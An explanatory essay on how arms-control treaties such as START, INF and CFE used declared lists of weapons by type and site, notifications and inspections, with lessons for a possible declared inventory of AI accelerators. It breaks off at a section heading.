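# Arms-control data exchanges of holdings by type and site, and what a declared inventory of AI accelerators would require

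## What a data exchange is and how its parts fit together

In an arms-control data exchange, each party to a treaty gives the others a full list of its holdings of certain weapons, on fixed dates and in an agreed format. The list gives the number of weapons of each type (a named model, such as one design of tank or missile) and where they are. Diplomats call each piece of equipment that the treaty counts and limits a treaty-limited item. A state's report of its own holdings is its declaration. The other parties compare the declaration with what their satellites show, and they send inspectors to count the items at some of the listed places.

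Most of the experience with data exchanges comes from two treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, it took effect on 5 December 1994, with Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan replacing the Soviet Union, and expired on 5 December 2009. The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It capped tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and took effect in November 1992. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* recounts how the treaty collapsed in 2023, when Russia withdrew and the NATO members suspended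 it.

Researchers now discuss a list of the same kind for AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply the power, cooling and network connections. Large AI models depend on accelerators for both training (the computation that produces a model) and deployment (running the finished model for its users). Inspectors can count accelerators because they are physical objects installed at particular sites, whereas a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, partly because verification looks relatively tractable there. Baker also sees a likely parallel with nuclear verifiers,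 who have had to keep track of items with civilian uses across a whole country.

### The five parts

A full system has an initial list of holdings, periodic updates, notifications between updates, inspections, and a commission that handles discrepancies.

The first list gives every figure as of a single date because weapons move. If one base reported in March and another in June, tanks moved between them in May could be counted twice or not at all. START's negotiators chose 1 September 1990, eleven months before signature. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), an official commentary on the document that held START's lists, this date gave each side time to study the other's figures before signing. By the time the treaty took effect, those figures were four years old, so the parties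 had to give each other new ones within 30 days. A number on the list did not count as agreed unless the parties specifically noted otherwise, so either side could dispute it later.

The update repeats the whole list with new figures. START's parties had to provide one within 30 days of the end of each six-month period. Under CFE, each state gave its updated data to all the others once a year. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, call this regular exchange the foundation of the verification system that grew out of the negotiations of the 1980s.

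A notification is a short message, sent between one data exchange and the next, that reports a single change, such as a move or a destruction. Under START, a party had five days to report an event that altered its figures. But a party moving a truck-borne or rail-borne missile launcher had to send one message at least 24 hours before the launcher left and another within 48 hours of its arrival, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress. The messages travelled through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that permanently linked the two governments. The treaty text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, gave the receiving side one hour to acknowledge each message.

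Inspectors then check the list against what is at each site. A baseline inspection, held soon after a treaty takes effect, checks the first list. START allowed one at each declared facility, between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect. After that, each side could make up to 15 visits a year to check updated figures, with no more than two at any one facility. According to the Congressional Research Service, these visits were meant to confirm information already obtained from the lists, notifications and satellites, not to serve as an independent source.

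Fifteen visits a year may sound thin. But the aim, as Mayhew and colleagues describe it, is selective checking with an acceptable chance of catching an inaccuracy, and a little arithmetic shows how that works. Suppose a state lists 60 bases and inspectors pick 15 different ones at random each year. A false figure at one base then has a 25 percent chance of drawing a visit within the year. If the state has falsified the figures at four bases, the chance that inspectors reach at least one of them is

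1 − (45 × 44 × 43 × 42) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 69 percent.

A small false declaration may go undetected for a while, but a large undeclared surplus has to be spread over several bases or concentrated at one, where a satellite may detect it. Short notice of inspections also matters, because staff at a base with two weeks' warning could drive the surplus away.

The parties take mismatches to a consultative commission, a standing body where they raise and settle questions about data. START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and CFE had the Joint Consultative Group, neither of which was a court. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the treaties between Washington and Moscow created no autonomous organization to collect data, rule on disputes or enforce the terms. Each government decides for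 itself whether the other is complying. Most of the questions that reach a commission are technical, and an explanation or a change of procedure resolves them. But a commission cannot settle a dispute if the governments do not want it settled. The 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after its commission had failed to resolve the two sides' accusations against each other.

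### Forty tanks

In a hypothetical exchange, state A lists 40 tanks of one type at a base called Northfield, as of 1 January. In March it sends six to an empty depot at Southport and notifies the other parties. In May inspectors from state B arrive at Northfield at short notice and count 34. On the following 1 January, A's update lists 34 tanks at Northfield and six at Southport.

Everything matches. Now remove the parts one at a time.

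Without the first list, B's inspectors could count 34 tanks but could not tell whether A should have had 34 there, or 20, or 40.

Without the notification, the inspectors find 34 tanks where the list has 40, and they cannot tell whether the other six were routinely transferred or hidden in a forest. Worse, A can explain any mismatch after the fact by claiming that missing tanks left last week or that extra ones arrived yesterday. A notification commits A to its account before it knows that an inspection is coming. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that START's movement notifications made it harder to secretly remove known missiles from the force or add hidden ones to it.

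Without the update, B would have to reconstruct A's holdings from individual messages, and one forgotten message would leave the running total permanently wrong. With the update, B can check that the old list, plus and minus the reported changes, equals the new list. If Northfield's count falls by six tanks and Southport's rises by only five, a tank is missing, and B can ask about it without sending anyone to either site.

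Without the inspection, the paperwork's consistency is weak evidence that it is accurate, because A wrote all of it. Northfield may have held 46 tanks from the start.

The commission gives the parties a place to raise discrepancies in private. Suppose the inspectors had counted 35 tanks. Perhaps one came back for repair and a clerk forgot to report it, or perhaps A wanted to find out what it could get away with. Without a commission, B could only ignore the extra tank or accuse A in public, and a public accusation is hard to take back. Drawing on the missile treaty that collapsed in 2019, Mayhew and colleagues argue that parties do better to raise compliance disputes early and in confidence, because positions harden once the disputes become public.

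The inspection in this example can test A's declaration only because A listed its tanks base by base. If A had declared only a national total of 2,000, counting 34 tanks or 340 at Northfield would have proved nothing. Baker makes the same argument about missiles. If Russia reports how many it has at each facility, one inspection can expose a false report, but if it reports only a total, the other side needs to know about many facilities before it can contradict that total.

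### Items that no list mentions

Suppose, though, that A keeps another ten tanks in a warehouse it has never declared. A leaves them out of the first list, the notifications and the update, and the inspectors who go to Northfield find exactly 34 tanks. B's count of A's tanks is then ten too low, even though all five parts have worked as intended.

A declaration is correct if the items it lists are at their stated locations, and complete if it leaves no items out. Mayhew and colleagues, who use these terms in writing about nuclear inspections, note that checking correctness and checking completeness can call for different methods and different degrees of intrusion.

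Inspectors check correctness in mostly simple ways. They count, measure and look at items, and they can also read serial numbers. Serial numbers help because a count of 34 tanks doesn't show whether they are the same 34 that A declared. A might have sent some of those elsewhere and replaced them with tanks from its warehouse. A unique identifier, a number or mark that tells one item from all others of its type, makes that substitution harder. START required one on every missile built for a mobile launcher.

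Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors at Northfield cannot see the warehouse. The main tool is national technical means, the treaty term for the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check another state's declaration. START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or impeding them through concealment, except for cover and shelters at missile bases. Another tool is the challenge inspection, a visit to a place or area that the inspected party has not listed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) includes challenge inspections among CFE's verification measures. START had a narrower measure, the suspect-site inspection, which was meant only to detect covert assembly of mobile missiles and was limited to facilities the parties had named in advance. Baker adds methods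 that need no treaty authorization: spies, whistleblowers, intelligence shared between governments, and monitoring of who buys the relevant equipment.

The Congressional Research Service treats national technical means, which include satellites, as the foundation of START's verification, whereas Mayhew and colleagues give that place to the data exchange. The two views are closer than they sound, because satellites supplied most of the information and the lists supplied claims that it could contradict. A photograph of ten tanks beside a warehouse shows only that a country owns tanks, unless the country has declared its sites and left the warehouse out, in which case the photograph is evidence that the declaration is incomplete. How much satellites can contribute also depends on the size of the object. Mayhew and colleagues expect them to be less useful for counting warheads than they were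 for counting missiles and bombers. An accelerator is smaller than a warhead and is kept indoors, so a satellite may find the data center but will not be able to count the chips inside.

Some rules bear on both questions. START allowed non-deployed missiles only at certain kinds of facility, such as storage, repair and production sites, or in transit between them, so finding one anywhere else proved a violation without a count of the rest. It also let each side post monitors outside factories that assembled mobile missiles, to count the missiles as they came out. An item recorded as it leaves the factory is hard to omit from later lists.

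Missiles built before the monitors arrived had no such record. The United States was not certain how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already produced, and it worried that some might stay hidden. A list of accelerators would have the same problem, since companies had bought and installed them for years before anyone proposed to count them. The Congressional Research Service concedes that START's rules would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra missiles. They were meant to complicate such an effort and to raise the risk of discovery if the hidden missiles ever mixed with the declared ones.

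American officials accepted that limit and considered a treaty verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the intermediate-range missile treaty. By that standard, ten hidden tanks hardly matter when each alliance may keep 20,000, but they would matter under a limit of 50. For the same reason, Mayhew and colleagues expect verification to become more intrusive as nuclear arsenals shrink.

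## From disputed totals to lists by site, 1973 to 1989

The first attempt to agree on figures of this kind failed. In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna on cutting their troops in Central Europe, which meant West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO called the talks Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). They lasted more than fifteen years without an agreement, and for most of that time the two sides argued about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had.

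The number mattered because NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same ceiling, about 700,000 ground troops each, so the size of each side's cut would depend on its starting figure. The Pact maintained that the two alliances were already about equal. According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the Pact first proposed that each side cut about 17 percent and saw no need to agree on a starting figure.

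### A gap of 174,700 soldiers

For two and a half years, only NATO had presented figures. On 10 June 1976 the Warsaw Pact presented its own, which gave it 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel, or 987,300 in all. NATO's estimate of the same forces was about 1,162,000. Ground forces accounted for 157,000 of the 174,700 difference. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have to remove about 262,000 ground troops by NATO's figures, but 105,000 by its own.

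Different counting rules may explain much of this. According to Brady, NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted people who did the jobs that ground forces normally do. In the months before the Pact presented its figures, Soviet negotiators had argued for excluding soldiers whose work civilians did in NATO armies, and the staff of military schools, clubs and institutes. Each exclusion would have lowered the Pact's total. But the Pact did not say which exclusions it had applied, and it refused to discuss its figures until NATO presented new ones. A Soviet deputy foreign minister answered "Not before your figures" when Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, asked that September whether the two sides could begin discussing how the Pact had arrived at its figures.

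NATO's figures had problems too. In December 1976 NATO presented a total of 731,000 ground troops, which left out the French forces in Germany because France refused to be included. Its earlier figure of 777,000 had apparently counted them. The Soviet delegate asked about the change the same day. NATO had also found 14,000 more of its own soldiers since 1973 by compiling the numbers more carefully.

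NATO's estimate of Warsaw Pact forces was even less reliable. A briefing by the CIA (1976) put Pact ground troops in Central Europe at 950,000, compared with the 925,000 that NATO had presented in 1973. Before the Pact had presented any figures, James Schlesinger, then US defense secretary, told President Ford that the intelligence agencies had raised their estimate by 70,000 in one year.

NATO's internal working paper *Data on Warsaw Pact Ground Forces 1972* (1972) suggests how such estimates were made. It covers the Pact's forces by country, with an annex on individual combat units, and gives both a wartime strength and an actual strength. For Soviet ground forces in East Germany, these are 326,256 and 309,919. The actual strength is 95 percent of the wartime strength, as it is for Soviet forces in Poland and in Czechoslovakia. NATO seems to have identified the units and then assumed how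 fully they were manned. Soviet negotiators said in 1976 that Pact units were not fully manned. If NATO was still assuming 95 percent manning across the whole area by then, actual manning of about 80 percent would account for the entire gap in ground troops.

Nobody could test that explanation against a total. In its briefing, the CIA counted 58 Pact divisions in Central Europe. A shortfall of 157,000 men could mean that the Pact had left out a dozen divisions, that each of the 58 had about 2,700 fewer men than NATO thought, or that the Pact had excluded a large class of clerks and construction troops. The total would be the same in each case. A list by unit and place would have distinguished these cases. If the Pact had listed a division at a given town with 10,000 men where NATO expected 12,700, the two sides would have argued about manning. If it had listed no division there, a satellite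 photograph could have shown that one was there.

In March 1978 the two sides exchanged more detailed breakdowns, which showed that the gap was largest in the Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for figures by division. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organized, and any list detailed enough to settle the dispute would have revealed at least part of that. NATO could not promise that figures by division would close the gap. An update in June 1980 showed a gap of the same size, about 150,000 ground troops.

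The two sides came closer on other matters. In June 1978 the Pact accepted the common ceiling of 700,000 in principle, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's figures, so the dispute over those figures remained unresolved. Brady reports that the Pact considered the discrepancy a bogus issue that NATO used to put off serious bargaining. Bluth, drawing on newly available archives, describes the Eastern side as trying to preserve its military advantages and constrain West Germany's forces. Those aims gave it a motive to report low figures, but they do not show that the figures were false, and the talks never established whether they were.

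NATO eventually dropped its demand for agreed figures at the start. On 5 December 1985 the United States announced that it would accept initial cuts of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers, followed by a three-year commitment by both alliances not to increase their forces (Reagan Library, 1985). According to the British government's account to Parliament, the parties would exchange figures after the first cuts and then verify them through agreed measures (Hansard, 1985). NATO was now asking the Pact for a declaration it could check on the ground, rather than for agreement with its intelligence estimates. Seven months later the White House complained that the Pact had not responded constructively (Reagan Library, 1986). The talks closed on 2 February 1989 without an agreement, as a British minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1989).

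Schlesinger had seen one solution years earlier. He urged Ford to keep asking for the withdrawal of a Soviet tank army, because the United States needed cuts it could verify and its ability to verify cuts in manpower was "minimal". Tanks could be counted regardless of who drove them. Later treaties on forces in Europe limited equipment.

### Two public tallies

Before the alliances changed their method, they disputed totals once more, this time in public. In November 1988 NATO published its count of both sides' forces in Europe and challenged the Pact to do the same, as the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reported. The Pact's defense ministers had already discussed publication that July. The minutes, in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), show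 the Soviet minister, Dmitrii Yazov, arguing for exact figures. He said NATO already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact published lower figures, Western intelligence would accuse it of lying, and if it published higher ones, inspectors would find out. Another Soviet general reminded the meeting that the Pact would release only totals, not broken down by country or theater.

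The Pact's figures appeared at the end of January 1989 and filled a page of *Pravda*. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* printed them beside NATO's:

| | Pact forces, Pact's count | Pact forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, NATO's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | 3,660,230 | 2,213,593 |
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 16,424 |
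| Artillery, rocket launchers and mortars | 71,560 | 43,400 | 57,060 | 14,458 |
| Helicopters | 2,785 | 3,700 | 5,270 | 2,419 |

The Pact reported about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO thought it had. If Yazov was right about how much NATO knew, almost all of that difference came from definitions rather than bad intelligence. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact also included smaller ones. NATO counted guns of 100 millimeters and larger, while the Pact started at 75 millimeters, and NATO had many more guns in that added range. The Pact included navies and air forces in its personnel figures, and NATO left them out. A US official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* said the Pact had also counted American forces with missions outside Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned that the two sides also treated equipment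 in storage differently.

These choices greatly affected the reported balance. NATO counted a Pact lead of about three to one in both tanks and artillery, while the Pact counted a lead of less than two to one in tanks and 1.25 to one in artillery. The Pact's ministers summed up their figures as "rough parity".

Nobody reconciled the two tallies. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had said earlier that January that long discussions of categories and counting methods could hold up the new negotiations on conventional forces. A European diplomat in Moscow told the Los Angeles Times that NATO, too, now cared more about limits for each category and ways to verify them than about a statistical baseline. The negotiators therefore had to agree on what counted as a tank before anyone counted tanks. Even with agreed definitions, the figures the Soviet Union handed over in November 1990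 started a new dispute.

### The SALT II data base

Washington and Moscow had meanwhile managed to agree on figures for their long-range nuclear weapons. On 18 June 1979 they signed SALT II, a treaty that limited missile launchers and heavy bombers, together with a memorandum that gave each side's numbers in ten categories. The categories included launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles, launchers of submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and they singled out launchers for missiles with MIRVs (several warheads, each with its own target). Both governments agreed on the figures for 1 November 1978, and each then declared its own figures for the day of signature. The main entries, from the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, were:

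| | US, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| – of these, for long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

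The list gave the treaty's limits an agreed starting point, which the Vienna talks never had. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, set a first ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers and a later one of 2,250. By the November 1978 figures, the United States had 2,284 and the Soviet Union 2,504, so the Soviet Union had to give up 104 to meet the first ceiling and another 150 to meet the second.

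The categories also showed changes that a total alone would not. Between the two dates, the Soviet Union's land-based launchers stayed at 1,398, but the number of those launchers for missiles with MIRVs rose by 32.

The list did not give the location of any silo, submarine or bomber. The two governments did not need locations because they were counting large objects that their satellites could find. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that verification was to rely on national technical means, with no physical presence on the other side's territory. Each government could compare the other's total with its own count of silos, whereas in Vienna each alliance had to estimate how many men were inside a barracks.

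Even these few totals were a large concession by Moscow. Soviet officials treated such figures as military secrets even when the Americans plainly had them. In earlier rounds of the strategic talks, American negotiators had supplied the numbers for both sides' weapons, and by their accounts a Soviet general once asked them not to discuss Soviet hardware in front of his own civilian colleagues. They also liked to tell how the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semyonov, remarked on handing over the figures that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The list signed by the Soviet government officially confirmed the numbers and set a precedent for asking for more.

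The parties were to review changes in the numbers at each regular session of their consultative commission and to update the list when the treaty took effect. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped seeking the Senate's approval. The treaty never took effect, so the data base never became a regular data exchange. It did show that the Soviet government would sign a list of its own weapons, in agreed categories and as of an agreed date.

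### The INF memorandum

The next list had to include locations because it covered mobile missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The best-known Soviet one was the SS-20, which was carried on and launched from a truck. According to a negotiating history released by the CIA, American delegates presented a draft memorandum on data during the last round of talks, between April and December 1987.

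The finished memorandum listed the missiles and launchers of each type as of 1 November 1987, then broke the figures down by named base, depot, repair shop or other facility, with geographic coordinates for each. It included site diagrams, photographs and the dimensions of each missile, so that inspectors could tell the types apart by measuring them. Until they were destroyed, missiles and launchers had to be at the listed sites or in transit between them. Each party had to give the other updated figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988, and within 30 days of the end of every six-month period after that. START later adopted and expanded this format.

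The baseline inspections ran from 1 July to the end of August 1988. American teams visited more than 100 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams visited the sites on the much shorter American list, in the United States and Western Europe. For the first time, officers from each side counted the other's missiles at the sites the other had declared.

In its first list, in November 1987, the Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s and 200 SS-23s, a shorter-range missile, but it eventually eliminated 654 and 239. Because the treaty banned all of these missiles, eliminating the extra ones resolved both discrepancies. If the treaty had let each side keep some, the 39 extra SS-23s would have raised awkward questions about how many the Soviet Union was entitled to.

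The harder question in Washington was whether the Soviet Union really had 650 SS-20s. Satellites could find the operating bases, but the Soviet list put 245 of the missiles in storage and other non-deployed locations, where estimates were much less certain. Some American intelligence estimates were hundreds higher than the Soviet figure. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, argued that Moscow was keeping a hidden force. Inspectors could not settle the matter because they could visit only sites connected with the Soviet declaration, not a suspicious warehouse elsewhere.

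The treaty's defenders replied that a hidden force would be of little use. Its crews could not test-fire the missiles or train openly with them, and after the deadline for destruction a photograph of even one would prove a violation. The Senate judged the risk acceptable and approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, but no count ever confirmed the figure. No hidden Soviet SS-20s have come to light since, which is decent evidence for the Soviet declaration, though it would be stronger if inspectors had been free to look for them.

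In 1990, after the fall of its communist government, East Germany disclosed that its own army had undeclared SS-23 missiles. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had them. Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, so they were no longer Soviet and did not belong on a Soviet list. The US government accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith by not disclosing the transfers. American inspectors had been in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but only at Soviet sites.

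Read narrowly, the memorandum covered only what the two parties held, not missiles that one of them had given to an ally, so the Soviet list may well have been correct. NATO's total in 1976 had similarly excluded French troops. The commission could not bind three other countries to a treaty they had not signed. The discrepancy ended only when the governments that held the missiles destroyed them, and Bulgaria did not finish until 2002.

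## What the CFE Treaty made each state list every year

The CFE Treaty applied the method of the INF memorandum, which had covered one class of missile held by two governments, to whole armies. When 22 states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, they also exchanged lists of their treaty-limited items at each garrison between the Atlantic and the Urals. The United States and Canada listed only their forces in Europe because their home territory lay outside that area.

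The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* sets the rules for these lists. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization*, a US government commentary that also covers the information protocol, the aim was for each state to describe its forces in enough detail for the others to monitor them reliably and at a tolerable cost. This mostly meant reporting down to the brigade or regiment, a unit of a few thousand soldiers at most. Inspectors could count one regiment's tanks in a day or two, and all of Europe had only a few thousand units of that size.

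### The contents of the list

The *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* prescribes six charts, down to the letter at the head of each column:

| Chart | One line for each | What the line gives |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formation or unit | Record number, name, the two headquarters above it |
| II | Type of equipment | Total holdings, with ground equipment also divided by zone |
| III | Unit or installation | Place, coordinates, numbers in each category |
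| IV | Site or region with equipment outside the regular forces | Place, numbers |
| V | Declared site | Place, point of entry, the units there and what they hold |
| VI | Point of entry for inspectors | Place, and whether they may arrive by air, sea or ground |

Chart I is an organization chart of the land and air forces. Every unit received a record number that it kept in all later exchanges, so a regiment remained traceable if it changed its name or moved to another town. The annual list gave quantities of equipment by type, with no record numbers for individual tanks, so a reader could not tell one T-72 from another.

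Chart II lists the totals that the Vienna negotiators had long argued over, which are sums of other entries. Chart III breaks them down by unit and gives each unit's coordinates to the nearest ten seconds of arc, or about 300 meters. States had to give numbers by type for divisions and smaller units. For larger formations they gave only category totals, which had to equal the sum of the units below.

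Chart III also covers storage depots, repair units, training establishments and military airfields, as well as some equipment that the treaty did not limit. This includes what the treaty called look-alikes, such as ambulances and command vehicles built on the same chassis as armored personnel carriers. If a state had not listed them, an inspector who found thirty in a shed would have had to wonder whether they were undeclared personnel carriers. Since they were listed, the inspector could ask the escorts to open the hatches and check that a vehicle had no room for an infantry squad.

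Chart IV covers equipment outside the regular forces. Many states had internal security troops with their own armored vehicles. A state had to list these troops' tanks and artillery by site and type, but gave only a total for each administrative region for their personnel carriers. States also listed decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal, by type and site.

Chart V repeats much of Chart III but sorts it by place instead of by unit, because inspectors visit places. The repetition helped catch mistakes, since if a clerk left a regiment out of one chart, the totals would not match those in another. It protected less well against lying, because a government could hide a regiment by leaving it out of every chart.

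The protocol's sixth part, which has no chart, required a state to keep reporting a declared site's location for three years after withdrawing all its listed equipment, if its forces still used the site. Tanks could easily return because the barracks and sheds were still there. Without this rule, a state could have emptied a garrison in December, dropped it from the list and refilled it in February, and the other states would have had no current entry showing them where to check.

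Finally, each December the states reported the numbers and types of equipment that had entered or left service over the previous twelve months, and those that had entered or left the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. These changes had to account for any difference between one year's totals and the next.

### Dates and thresholds

The first lists gave figures for the day of signature. Each state then had 90 days to correct them, and a corrected figure counted as if the state had supplied it at signature. Further full lists were due 30 days after the treaty took effect and at the end of its 40-month reduction period. The states also exchanged lists every 15 December, with figures valid on the following 1 January.

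A CFE list gave expected holdings for a date shortly ahead, whereas START's lists described a date already past. A state had to know in mid-December what each regiment would hold on New Year's Day. All parties therefore had a current list at the start of the year.

Between annual lists, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in the organization of its forces, such as the disbanding of a regiment. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more from the last list, the state had five days to report the new figure.

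The second rule was much looser than START's, which required a notification for every change in the figures. A regiment with 94 tanks could gain or lose nine without a notification. If every regiment in an army of 2,000 tanks grew by 9 percent in the spring, 180 tanks would be missing from the list until December, and no notification would be late. Tanks move far more than missile silos do, and a notification for every change would have overwhelmed the ministries that had to send and read them. But under the looser rule the list was only roughly right by autumn, so inspectors needed a way to tell ordinary changes from a false declaration.

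### Equipment that did not count

The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), a revision that never took effect, restates the exemptions from the treaty's limits: equipment still in manufacture, equipment used only for research and development, museum pieces, decommissioned items, items awaiting export, some vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces, and equipment in transit.

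The protocol does not give reasons for these exemptions, but most are easy to infer. Without the exemption for transit, an American tank battalion waiting for a ship in a German port on its way from Texas to the Middle East would have counted against NATO's allowance. States left equipment in transit off the list only if it came from outside the area, was bound for a destination outside it and stayed no more than seven days. The time limit prevented a state from keeping a division in the area indefinitely by describing it as in transit.

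The negotiators exempted tanks awaiting export because a country that builds them for foreign customers always has some finished ones on hand, and counting those would have forced it to cut its own army in order to sell abroad. But a tank awaiting export works as well as any other, and the state can redirect it, so the treaty still required states to report such equipment. Every year, each state had to give the total numbers awaiting export, and an identifiable location for any site that normally had more than 15 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces, more than five combat aircraft or more than ten attack helicopters. If the equipment was at a declared site, the state had to mark it "export" in Chart V, and inspectors had to be able to tell it apart from the counted equipment.

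States exploited the exemption for equipment designated for export. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, reports that a number of countries used this label to reduce the quantity they had to destroy. The label describes what a state intends to do with its equipment, which inspectors cannot verify by counting.

States gave only a total in each category for research equipment, without listing types. A list of prototypes by type and place would have revealed to rivals what a country was developing and where. The negotiators could accept this secrecy because test vehicles are few. States marked any declared site that held such equipment "research" and gave the number there, so that inspectors would not mistake a prototype for an undeclared tank.

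Decommissioned equipment could be kept at no more than eight sites. The wording was unclear about whether this limit applied to each state or to each alliance. According to the US commentary on *Article IX*, it applied to each state, because the exemption for this equipment concerns the practices of individual governments.

### How the list set the number of inspections

Inspectors visited one object of verification at a time, and each visit used up one of the allowed inspections. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, an object of verification was normally a brigade, a regiment or a separately located battalion that held treaty-limited items. Storage depots, repair units, training establishments and military airfields could also qualify. A declared site was a place with at least one object of verification, and a large garrison might have several.

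Each state's list determined how many visits it had to accept:

| Phase | Share of objects open to inspection | For a state with 200 objects | Of these, challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days (baseline) | 20 percent | 40 | up to 6 |
| Next three years, during reductions | 10 percent a year | 20 a year | up to 3 a year |
| 120 days after reductions | 20 percent | 40 | up to 6 |
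| From then on | 15 percent a year | 30 a year | up to 6 a year |

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, another US government commentary, explains the changes from phase to phase. Inspectors used the first 120 days to check the initial lists and the later 120 days to check that states had come down to their limits. The share fell in between because inspectors were also watching equipment being destroyed, and those visits had no quota. In the permanent phase, a given regiment could expect inspectors about once in seven years.

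The two alliances had disagreed about this formula. According to Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991), NATO wanted the number of inspections to depend on a country's area and amount of equipment, while the Warsaw Pact wanted it to depend on the number of military units and sites. By one outside estimate, NATO's formula would have produced 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. NATO objected that the Pact's formula would favor states with a few large arsenals over those with many small ones, but accepted it in return for higher percentages than Moscow had first offered.

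After the corrections of February 1991, the NATO countries listed 1,899 objects of verification and the former Warsaw Pact countries 1,507. The Soviet Union had 910, Germany 470 and Luxembourg two.

NATO's objection was sound, and the formula was also flawed because the inspected state drew up the list of objects. A state could treat battalions within 15 kilometers of each other as one location, which reduced its number of objects and therefore the number of visits. One of the treaty's first disputes was over the number of objects the Soviet Union declared.

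Allies could also use up a state's inspection quota, because their visits counted against it just as a rival's did. The negotiators therefore limited each state to five visits a year to any one ally. Koulik and Kokoski calculate that the six former Pact members could still have carried out up to 150 inspections a year on one another. Their combined quota was 15 percent of 1,507 objects, or about 226, so these inspections could in principle have used up two-thirds of it. But the Pact had already collapsed by then, and its former members had little reason to protect one another.

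These inspections did not cover some equipment that counted toward the limits. Naval infantry and coastal defense forces had tanks, but their units were not objects of verification. The US Senate committee that reviewed the treaty noted in *Inspections and Verification* that inspectors could reach such forces only through challenge inspections.

For a challenge inspection, the visiting team drew a boundary around an area of up to 65 square kilometers, no more than 16 kilometers across, anywhere outside the sites already open to it. The host then had two hours to accept or refuse. A host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited items, but otherwise risked only suspicion. The refused request did not count against the quota, and the team could pick another area or a declared site instead. Governments had reason to want the right to refuse,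 since the area might include an intelligence station or private property. When Germany ratified the treaty, it announced that inspectors outside military installations would not enter homes and would enter other buildings only during business hours.

The right of refusal was part of a broader reluctance to accept intrusive verification. During the negotiations, Houser (1990) assumed in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that both alliances would accept only the least intrusive system possible, with no costly technology and no long-term foreign presence. The final treaty largely fits that assumption. According to Koulik and Kokoski, the negotiators left out measures such as monitors at factories and sophisticated electronic tags on equipment. Inspectors could record serial numbers only in special cases, mainly when a state destroyed or converted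 equipment.

### One garrison from list to count

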